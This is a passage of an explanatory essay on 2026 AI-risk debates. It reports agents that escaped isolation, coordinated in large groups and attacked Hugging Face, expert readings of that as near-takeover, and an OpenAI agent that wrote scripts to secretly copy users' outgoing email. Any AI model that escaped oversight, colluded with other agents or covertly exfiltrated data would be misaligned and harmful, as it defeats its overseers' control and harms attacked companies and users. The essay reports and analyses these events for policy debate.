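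The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks. All groups were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

Evidence about readers is weaker evidence about institutions, because a reader can worry about two risks at once, while a laboratory has to divide its budget between them. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that safety research concentrates on what models are capable of, and that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals use AI. The leading companies' release thresholds also leave out most fraud and surveillance. This doesn't prove that fear of extinction caused these gaps. Testing that would require data on how grants, staff and legislators' time are allocated.

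### How the events of 2026 looked to each side

Most people who fear loss of control treated the Hugging Face attack as a warning. When Cotra began investigating it, she expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). Instead, she found that 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had formed large teams, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. She wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, and feared that later groups would hide their tracks better. Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, and that the agents mainly lacked an ambition to take over completely and a view of people as obstacles.

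Sceptics objected to the language as well as the conclusion. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeated a description of the agents as a series of secret AI "civilizations". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) criticised even the word "rogue" as an unhelpful way of treating software as human. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* found little evidence that the agents had acted of their own volition, but added that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. That is correct, so the argument about volition settles very little. A company whose servers have been attacked needs to know whether the attacker will adapt, and it can find out without deciding whether the attacker has a mind.

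Some of the dispute is about definitions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke in November of "significant loss of control events", according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The same article reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents, but it stopped them once it understood what was happening. The attack doesn't meet the stricter definition of Bengio and colleagues, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

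Kapoor and Narayanan have moved somewhat closer to their opponents' position. They still see the incidents mainly as a security failure, and think an extra dollar does more good spent on controlling agents from outside than on aligning them. But they now call for urgent action on cyberattacks, because agents can carry these out by themselves, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. The remaining disagreement is about whether outside controls can keep up with more capable systems, which Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic about and Christiano is not.

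There was less evidence that year on the other two arguments. Nobody is known to have attempted a coup with AI. The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department is relevant to that risk because it concerned whether a supplier may refuse some military uses. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the action against Anthropic as a worrying example of government control over AI. The other argument concerns easily obtained means of destruction. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Thompson cited AI's growing abilities in hacking and biology as a reason for extraordinary government powers. Hacking tools became much more powerful in 2026, but no attack came close to the devastation that Bostrom had in mind.

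In an interview quoted by Zvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano also said that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed using it for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system would leak or be stolen. A pause meant to prevent loss of control could therefore lead to misuse, unless the company had first improved its security against theft.

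A defence against misuse may have produced misaligned behaviour. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. If that suspicion is right, developers can't assume that work against one risk leaves the other unchanged.
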